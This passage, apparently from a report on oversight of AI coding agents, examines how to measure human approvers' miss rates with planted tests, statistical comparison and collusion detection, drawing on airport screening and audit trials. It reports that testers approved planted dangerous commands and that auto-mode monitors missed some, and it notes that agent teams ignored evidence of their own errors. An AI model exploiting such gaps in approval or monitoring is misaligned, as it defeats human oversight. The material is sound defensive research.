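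Estimates from a small number of tests can still be misleading. An approver who catches all 30 test requests could have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, because someone who misses 10% of bad requests has a 4% chance (0.9 to the 30th power) of a perfect score. As a rule of thumb, after n tests with no misses, miss rates up to about 3/n remain plausible. Chance can also make an approver's score too low. An approver with a true miss rate of 20% has a 12% chance of missing four or more tests out of ten. In a department of 50 such approvers, about six would have a measured miss rate at least twice their true rate.

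People who pay online workers to label data have long used this method, and call the test items "gold" or "golden" questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 10,000 requests, that means 100 tests. If the true miss rate is 20%, the rate measured from 100 tests would usually fall between 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to tell Maya from Tom, but not from a colleague who misses 25%. The same paper warns that workers come to recognize questions repeated from a small pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that the method is also vulnerable to collusion among workers.

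Adding test requests also changes the error rate they are meant to measure, because people are more willing to report a problem when problems are common. Adding 100 bad requests to Maya's 10,000 raises the share of bad ones from 0.5% to 1.5%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease. When targets became rare, people's decision threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Miss rates in such experiments can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets are rarer.

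The shift was larger still, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. People probably learn to expect nothing after a long run of "correct, nothing there". An organization that immediately confirms each harmless approval might have the same effect on its approvers. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate the size of the threshold shift, and most of the comparisons were between target rates of 2–5% and about 50%. The effect of a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is therefore uncertain, but a miss rate measured during heavy testing is probably too low. Experiments with planted cases, covered in the next section, better show whether the tests also make people more careful.

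### Comparing approvers fairly

An approver's miss rate depends partly on how hard her planted tests were. Suppose approvers on average miss 40% of hard tests and 10% of easy ones. Maya had 40 hard tests and 10 easy ones, so an average approver would have missed 16 + 1 = 17 of them, and she missed 15. A third approver, Lena, had 10 hard tests and 40 easy ones, so an average approver would have missed 4 + 4 = 8, and she missed 12. Maya did slightly better than expected and Lena missed 50% more than expected, even though Lena's raw miss rate was lower, at 24% against Maya's 30%.

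Random assignment is the best protection against this problem because it gives every approver a similar mix of cases, even in aspects of difficulty that nobody has thought to record. If specialists have to handle certain requests, the organization can compare each person's misses with the expected number, as above. Health statisticians do this for hospitals. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* notes that a hospital with many elderly patients would be expected to have a higher death rate, and warns against simply ranking hospitals in a league table.

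A funnel plot is an alternative to ranking. It shows each approver as a dot, with the number of tests on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. Curved lines mark the range that chance alone would usually produce around the group average. If the average is 20%, the 95% limits for n tests are roughly

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

which gives 12–28% for 100 tests and 16–24% for 400. The lines close in as n grows, hence the name. A miss rate of 26% is unremarkable after 100 tests and well outside the limits after 400.

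For ten tests, the formula gives limits of −5% and 45%. A miss rate can't be negative, and the actual distribution is lopsided, so exact probabilities are better when there are few tests. Neuburger, Cromwell and colleagues (2011) similarly warn in *Funnel plots for comparing provider performance based on patient-reported outcome measures* that symmetric limits may produce more false alarms when hospital data are skewed.

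Adjustment for difficulty is never complete, so with enough data almost everyone will fall outside the limits for some harmless reason. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes the usual solution, a funnel that stops narrowing at high volumes. If ordinary differences between approvers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for example, the upper limit at 400 tests rises from 24% to about 31%. The plot is then good for finding people who are unlike their colleagues, but it can't show whether the whole group is bad, because nobody stands out if everyone misses 70%. The organization therefore also needs a fixed standard for how many misses it will accept.

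Shrinkage deals with small samples by moving each person's estimate towards the group average, and it moves the estimate further when the person has taken fewer tests. Suppose approvers' true miss rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A common statistical model (the beta-binomial) treats this as equivalent to adding 15 tests with 3 misses to each approver's record. Someone who misses 4 tests out of 10 then gets an estimate of (3 + 4)/(15 + 10) = 28%, not 40%. Someone who misses 40 out of 100 gets 37%, and someone who misses none out of 30 gets about 7%, not zero. These estimates are more accurate on average, but they are unfair to approvers who have taken few tests and whose true miss rates are far above or below the group average.

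Testing many people also produces false alarms. If a company checks 200 equally good approvers with a test that wrongly flags 1 in 20, it will flag about ten of them. If it repeats the test every month, it will flag most of them at least once within two years. Dividing the test's false-alarm rate by the number of people tested (the Bonferroni correction) keeps false alarms rare but makes careless approvers harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to use a loose limit to decide whose work to re-review and a strict one before accusing anybody. Health regulators work in a similar way. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a move to "risk-based" regulation, which directs inspectors to where they are most needed.

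### When nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes no expert is available to re-review decisions, or experts disagree, as the personas in Turan's simulation did. The organization can then have several approvers judge the same requests separately and compare their decisions to estimate each one's error rate.

Suppose Maya and Tom both judge the same 10,000 requests and an expert checks only the ones that either of them refused. The expert finds 4 bad requests that both caught, 36 that only Maya caught and 1 that only Tom caught. If they fail independently, the number that both missed is about

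36 × 1 / 4 = 9.

This makes 50 bad requests in all, and Maya missed 10 of them, which gives the correct 20%. Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. With counts as small as 1 and 4, the estimate is very rough, and it can also be systematically too low. Suppose there were another 50 bad requests that looked so ordinary that neither approver would ever refuse them. The expert's counts and the estimate would stay the same, but Maya's true miss rate would be 60%. Chang and Zhang prove that the estimate is a minimum as long as each approver is at least as likely to catch a bad request that the other caught as one that the other missed.

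Dawid and Skene's 1979 method doesn't need an expert. They developed it to recover patients' true answers from several inconsistent records, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model gives each judge a "confusion matrix", which for an approver contains just the miss rate, the false refusal rate and their complements. To fit the model, one can start by assuming that the majority is right about every request and calculating everyone's error rates. One then uses those rates to estimate how likely each request is to be bad, giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

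A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose each of three judges, A, B and C, is equally likely to be wrong about bad and acceptable requests. A and B agree on 74% of requests, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Double each rate and subtract 1, so that pure chance scores 0, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If the judges' errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two judges' individual scores. So A's score is

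√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

which means A is right 90% of the time. In the same way, B is right 80% of the time and C 60%. Nobody had to know a single right answer, although one does have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Suppose that B and C collude by always giving the same answer, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every request, and each agrees with A on 58%. The same formula now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 58%, although A is still right 90% of the time. Honest judges who share a blind spot cause a smaller error of the same kind.

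Keddie and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. Each simulated patient had four blood tests that tended to miss the same infections, and a culture that erred independently. Ignoring the shared errors in the statistical model affected the estimates for the culture most. The model's 95% intervals for how often the culture correctly cleared healthy people contained the true value only 8% of the time, compared with 97% when the model allowed for shared errors. They therefore recommend allowing for shared errors even when nobody is sure they exist. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a way to do this when the pattern of shared errors is unknown.

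These corrections need some judges whose errors are independent. Chang and Zhang show that if all the judges share an error, no analysis of their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many judges there are. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the method also assumes each judge behaves the same way throughout, which a tiring approver doesn't. With a base rate of 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 requests contains about five bad ones, too few to estimate anyone's miss rate. Dawid and Skene's method is more useful for agreeing on the right answers to a set of difficult cases, which the organization can then plant as tests.

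### Decision times

The log already records how long each request was open, and a short time can rule out careful reading. Someone reading at 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds for a 400-word request, so an approver who opened it for two seconds didn't read it. A long time doesn't show that the approver read the request, since it may have been open on the screen while they were away from the desk.

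How an approver's decision time varies across requests is more informative than the average. An approver who spends eight seconds on a one-line request and eight seconds on a two-page one is probably not reading the longer one, unless they are an expert who knows which line matters. A confused beginner may take a long time and still get it wrong. To find out whether fast decisions are worse, the organization has to compare decision times with results from re-review or planted tests. If fast approvals contain more misses, it can use speed to choose what to re-review next. The link will probably weaken if the organization starts disciplining people for speed, since they can easily wait before clicking.

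Times are also useful for comparing how the same approver treats different requesters, which matters for detecting collusion.

### Pairs that meet too often

Suppose a company's software assigns each request at random to one of 20 approvers. If one requester submits 400 requests, each approver should receive about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4. An approver who handled 60 of them would be about nine standard deviations above the expected number.

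The probability of getting 60 or more by chance is about 5 in 100 trillion. But the company picked out this pair because it was the most extreme of all 20 × 20 = 400, so it should multiply the probability by 400. The result is about 1 in 50 billion, which is still too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The correction matters more for less extreme counts. An approver has a 0.7% chance of receiving 32 or more of a requester's 400 requests, but if all 20 requesters submit 400 requests, two or three of the 400 requester-approver pairs should reach 32 by luck. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the company should ignore counts under 39.

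The calculation shows that the requests weren't assigned at random, but not why. The approver and requester may work the same night shift, or the approver may be the only one who understands the requester's database. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusion in academic peer review, makes this point about reviewers who ask for particular papers. Colluders choose papers they could plausibly want to review, so auditors should compare each reviewer's choices with what their expertise would predict, and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

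Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, carried out such an investigation in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Brokers there submit import declarations for importers, and software is supposed to assign each declaration to a customs inspector at random, with faster inspectors getting more. For each half-year, the researchers compared each inspector's share of a broker's declarations with that inspector's share of all declarations. They simulated random assignment thousands of times to see how large a gap chance could produce. About 10% of declarations were handled by inspector-broker pairs that were matched more often than random assignment would plausibly produce.

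They then looked for innocent explanations. Work schedules and types of goods didn't account for the result, and a second method, which used shrinkage to guard against flukes in small samples, gave almost the same answer. They also found almost no excess pairing among declarations that were exempt from tax or inspection, where nobody had much reason to interfere.

The suspicious declarations were riskier than others to begin with, but the inspectors treated them more leniently. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher than expected, clearance was about 20%, or roughly four hours, faster. Inspectors were also about 3 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average of 8%. These comparisons accounted for each inspector's usual speed and strictness. Chalendard and colleagues did not observe any bribes, but when they showed the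 port manager the results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

Ordinary performance figures would have been misleading. The inspectors most involved in the scheme collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the scheme brought them the most valuable shipments. An approver who handles the largest payments and has the best figures in the department could be in the same position.

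### After random assignment is enforced

In November 2017 Madagascar's customs service handed the assignment of inspectors to an outside company. Excess pairing fell almost to zero, but it came back about four months later because IT staff had found a way to stop some declarations from reaching the company. About 7% of declarations bypassed the random assignment during the period studied, and pairs that met too often handled 36% of those. The company found the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. An organization can do the same check by matching every action an agent carried out against the requests that were randomly assigned.

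Reassignments need checking as well. The port manager moved 6% of declarations from one inspector to another. He was more likely to move a declaration when the software had sent it to someone other than the broker's usual inspector.

If nobody bypasses the assignment, counting how often each requester and approver are paired won't expose collusion, since colluders meet no more often than anyone else. Colluders also gain less, because with 20 approvers a requester's one accomplice receives only 1 request in 20. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes a similar defense in peer review, which limits how often collusion can succeed by capping the probability of any particular match. It lowered the quality of the matches by 5–15%. For approvers, lower match quality would mean database requests going to people who know little about databases.

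The company still has to detect favorable treatment. Random assignment gives each approver a fair sample of a requester's work, so the company can compare approvers' refusal rates directly. But refusals are rare. If approvers normally refuse 0.5% of requests, an approver who reviews 240 requests from one requester in a year has a 30% chance of refusing none of them by luck. After correcting for 400 approver-requester pairs, the company would need about 1,800 consecutive approvals for a pair's record to be statistically significant, which would take seven and a half years at 20 requests a month. Every request has a decision time, so decision times may show a difference sooner, as they did in Toamasina. A difference in decision times would only justify re-reviewing the pair's approvals.

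### Why planted tests miss selective betrayal

Suppose Maya has agreed to approve two false payments a year for a friend and does the rest of her job as before. She still catches 80% of planted tests, as she would if she were honest. Her test results are equally likely whether or not she is corrupt, so they can't change the odds that she is. If the company thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that she was corrupt before the tests, it should still think so after 1,000 tests.

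Planting tests under the friend's name helps only if Maya can't tell them from the payments she agreed to approve. If she and the friend have agreed on particular payments in advance, she can refuse everything else that looks wrong, including the tests. The company might then trust her more because of her test results and give her larger payments to review.

Re-reviewing even a random fifth of Maya's approvals would have only a 36% chance of including at least one of the two false payments. If the friend's account is new, re-reviewing every payment to a new payee would include both and take far less work.

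## Experiments that plant bad requests

Planted tests measure carelessness, but they won't expose someone like Maya, who lets through only the payments she has agreed on with a friend. In 2026, researchers tried these tests on people who supervise coding agents. Airports have used them on baggage screeners for more than twenty years, long enough to show how many tests it takes to judge one person and what can go wrong.

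### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, away from their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

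The testers refused the planted command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a program that reviews the agent's actions in place of a person, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports the number of times the testers and auto mode disagreed, so we can work out the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
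|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The sample is large, so chance has little effect on these results. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 11.6% to 15.8% for the testers and 86.9% to 90.7% for auto mode. The testers missed about 86% of the bad requests, close to the miss rate of Tom, the invented example in the previous section.

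The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. If their failures had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only 6. Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers' refusals raises that to 89.6%. A human reviewing the commands that auto mode allowed would have added very little here, although people might behave differently if a program had already removed the obvious cases.

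Anthropic doesn't report how many acceptable commands the testers refused in this experiment, and an approver who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier figures for auto mode on real traffic, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. This miss rate is higher than the 11% in the experiment, perhaps because real cases are less clear-cut than "clearly dangerous" ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but he also points to the 11% that auto mode missed. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in what an agent reads.

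The setting could have raised or lowered the testers' catch rate. A tester in a throwaway environment has little to lose, and deleting every file on a machine that someone will soon wipe isn't obviously wrong. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. So 13.6% is a poor guide to the catch rate at any particular company, but it does show that a large group of paid professionals can let a clearly dangerous command through most of the time.

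### What a single test can't show

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes the group, not any individual tester. Every tester may have had the same 13.6% chance of catching a bad command, or 13.6% of them may have read every prompt while the rest read none. With one test per person, both cases give the same figures.

A second test would help show whether all testers are equally likely to catch a planted command or the same careful minority catches it each time. Only 1.8% of testers would catch both commands in the first case, compared with 13.6% in the second. If everyone has the same chance, the organization needs a better approval screen or fewer prompts. If a careful minority catches the commands, the organization could send dangerous requests to them. It has no good reason to reprimand people who fail or promote people who pass until it has tested them repeatedly.

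### Tired testers or hasty ones

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but that interpretation depends on how the experimenters chose when to run each test. Anthropic says only that the test came "partway through each session" and doesn't report whether they randomized the timing or how many testers got a late test.

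Without randomization, the drop could appear even if nobody tired. Suppose 80% of testers are careful, catch 20% of dangerous commands, and get through 40 prompts in a session because they stop to read. The other 20% are hasty, catch 5%, and get through 80 prompts. Both groups see the early tests, so the average catch rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. After 50 prompts, only the hasty testers are left, and the rate is 5%. These invented figures match Anthropic's result, although no individual tester's catch rate changes.

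Planting the bad request at a randomly chosen prompt for each tester would fix this, provided they all worked long enough to reach it. An organization testing its own approvers could improve on that design by testing the same person both early and late in the day.

The number of late tests also matters. If 100 testers got a late test and 5 caught it, the 95% interval would be roughly 2% to 11%. That is still below 17%, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone, whatever else caused it.

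### Thirty-six people and a plausible mistake

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that take more work to find than a dangerous command visible on the screen. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

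In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers how sure they are is therefore unlikely to identify the careless ones.

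In 65 of the 71 tasks, the reviewers did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at the evidence without understanding what it meant. An approval log that records only "reviewer ran a test" would not show these differences.

Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, and they were not typing for 62% of the time on caught defects, compared with 43% on missed ones. Some of the extra minutes presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer people looked before noticing a defect. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those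 groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People may approve an agent's actions less carefully than they review finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

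Approvers also cannot count on the agents to warn them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Real bombs are so rare at airports that nobody can score a baggage screener on them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), in which the X-ray machine's software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the item was fictional, the screener sees a message saying so and examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who misses a fictional item also gets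 a message.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, because of EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose scores fall below a minimum, and that those screeners must pass a test before returning to work. These consequences make it important to know how much of a score is luck.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared each screener's hit rate on even days with their hit rate on odd days. Among 333 screeners of cabin bags, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The fictional items in cabin bags were so easy to detect that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the small differences between screeners were largely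 chance. The checked-baggage system also used complete stored images, which kept the difficulty of each test constant.

The largest analysis, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covers about 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. It measures reliability, meaning the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The number of tests each screener needed slightly more than doubled over the four years:

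| | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 tests | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 tests | 324 | 728 |

A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted these data well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If 93 tests give 0.7, twice as many give 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners had seen too few fictional items to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9.

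Reliability fell because the average hit rate rose past 90% and the screeners performed more alike. It isn't clear from the data whether they became more skilled or came to know the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Anthropic's testers were near the opposite extreme, where almost everybody fails. A test that hard distinguishes between people just as poorly, so an organization with approvers like that would need easier tests to compare them.

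These numbers don't apply directly to approval queues, because reliability depends on how much the people being tested differ. Telling Maya from Tom takes far fewer tests than ranking 700 trained screeners who are all fairly good. Low reliability can also be harmless. If every approver catches 95% of well-made tests, the organization can't rank them but has little need to.

Judging screeners by hit rate alone also favors those who raise the alarm at everything. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without a fictional item ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms were justified, because real bags sometimes contain forbidden items. The checked-baggage system avoided this ambiguity by also planting images of harmless bags, which made it possible to measure each screener's false alarm rate.

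### Smuggling tests

Governments, police forces and airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests of cabin baggage. The airport ran these tests itself, and the 79% depends heavily on how well its staff chose to hide the items. The odds of detection were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

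Screeners who did well on fictional items also did better on real ones. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of detection, which would take an average screener's detection rate from 79% to roughly 85%. The link is modest, but it is the best evidence that planted tests measure real detection ability. An earlier comparison that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

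The screeners caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the smuggled ones. TIP scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they miss. Approvers' scores will probably have the same limitation if an organization's planted requests are easier to spot than real bad requests.

Covert tests also include bag searches and pat-downs, so they check more than what one person notices. In an equivalent test of approvals, an auditor would submit a request through the normal channels under an ordinary account. This would test whether the software sends the request to the right person, whether the approver reads it, and whether an escalation gets an answer.

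### Whether the tests make people more careful

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Buser and colleagues cite several studies for this finding, including experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005 and 2007. The later analysis by Caruso and colleagues, described in the previous section, attributes the effect mainly to a greater reluctance to report a target. Riz à Porta and colleagues list the same reluctance among the difficulties of professional screening. TIP is partly meant to reduce it by making threats more common and telling screeners how they are doing.

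The signal detection model from the previous section shows what this might be worth. One approver there had a sensitivity of 3, treated a miss as ten times worse than a needless refusal, and missed 31% of bad requests. Suppose that approver handles 10,000 requests, 50 of them bad, and the organization adds 300 planted bad requests that look like real ones. Bad requests rise from 0.5% to 3.4% of the total, and an approver who adjusts fully to the new rate becomes stricter:

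| | No planted requests | 300 planted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 31% | 12% |
| False refusal rate | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Real bad requests approved | 15 | 6 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 62 | 321 |

The tests have made the approver more likely to refuse requests but no better at telling good ones from bad. The approver catches about nine more real bad requests and refuses about 260 more acceptable ones, or 28 needless refusals for every extra catch. That trade is worthwhile for a company worried about losing its database, but not if missing a bad request does only ten times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one.

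Real people may not adjust this way, and the evidence on approvers is thin. In one browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, about 34% of the commands were threats, and across 409,000 decisions the average player missed about a third of them. Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command in a whole session, missed 86%. But the players knew they were looking for threats and chose to play, so the difference can't be attributed to frequency alone. The high rate of threats also led some players to block too many safe commands. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

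In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about equally often before and after, but they understood better what their later checks revealed. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, said that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Because everyone received the feedback, practice may account for part of the improvement.

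The same study suggests that people become more alert after seeing a failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from only six people and tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. If the result holds up, a monthly test would measure approvers' performance but wouldn't keep them alert.

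Approvers may also draw the wrong conclusion from the messages that follow a test. In the invented queue above, 300 of the 350 bad requests are planted, so an approver who spots one will learn six times out of seven that it was a drill. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has added nothing to it. Frequent covert tests help counter that assumption. TIP sends no message when a screener correctly passes a harmless bag, which avoids a problem that Caruso and colleagues' results point to.

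None of these studies compares similar approvers with and without planted tests. An organization with enough approvers could do this by randomly assigning half of them to regular tests for three months, then giving everyone the same single surprise test. It would need about 240 approvers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 24%.

### Tests that people recognize

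If approvers can recognize a planted request, the test measures how well they spot tests, not how well they spot bad requests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correction for this, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. 65% of the images looked wrong when the software projected the item onto loose things in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag. Screeners could end up looking for badly placed pictures instead of weapons.

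Planted requests can look wrong if they don't fit the agent's recent work. For example, a command to delete a customer table stands out if the agent has spent the morning working on a website's fonts. The safest approach is probably to take refused requests and near misses from the organization's own history, alter them slightly, and place them among requests of the same kind.

The supply of test requests also has to be large. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. The average screener saw 345 fictional items in six months, so they would see a given image about once every three years. An approver who takes 100 tests a year from a pool of 20 would see each test five times a year on average.

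Online surveys use attention checks, which are known-answer questions much like the "gold" ones in the previous section. Wu and colleagues put two in their survey of developers. Of 583 submissions, they removed 27 for failing the checks and another 251 for unusually short completion times. They note that AI agents can now pass attention checks, and one discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:". An approver could likewise paste each request into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The approver's test scores might even improve, but they would measure the chatbot, and the organization would lose the independent human judgment it was paying for.

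### Fair and harmless tests

People resent trick questions, especially when they think they answered correctly. The reviewer personas in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, so testing people on the disputed actions would mainly cause arguments. But the airport results show that easy tests don't reveal differences between people. The best test has an answer that is hard to find but impossible to dispute afterwards, like the billing code that ignored refunds. Discussing a failure with the person who was tested, as the airport did after each covert test, can also show the organization that the test was bad.

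Every planted request has to be harmless whether the approver says yes or no. Anthropic changed only the words on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. An organization that copies this should make sure that approving a planted request can't authorize anything later, particularly if the approval screen offers an option such as "don't ask again". If the approver says no, the agent may still need an answer to the genuine request that the test replaced. A good way to get one is to show the approver the genuine request afterwards, just as airport screeners see the bag again without the fictional item.

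A conscientious approver who sees an agent trying to delete the customer records might not only refuse the request but also shut the agent down, cancel its passwords or alert the security team. Someone on duty has to know about the test and be able to stop the response before it disrupts real work.

Software that shows an approver one command while the agent runs another is itself dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could collect real approvals for the wrong actions. Few people should have access to it. The log should keep both the text the approver saw and the command that ran, with a mark, hidden from the approver, that identifies the entry as a test so that a later auditor doesn't mistake it for a real approval.

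## Field trials of checking the checkers

Field trials with pollution auditors, telephone fundraisers and hospital staff give better evidence than the planted-request experiments do about what makes people more careful, although none of the participants were approving an AI agent's actions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

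Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for two years. They picked 233 of 473 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
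- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also backchecked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust) at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. In the backchecks, 59% of plants exceeded the limit, while the auditors had reported 7% over it.

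The backchecks did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if the plants' true emissions did. True emissions could cluster there if plants cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could meet it. Some plants were also much cleaner than their reports showed, probably because inventing a passing figure cost less than measuring the emissions.

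Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 81%, to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on recruiting better firms. An approver's miss rate may likewise depend as much on working arrangements as on the approver, and a person who does badly in one queue might do well in another.

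Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The estimated drop depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

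### Four changes at once

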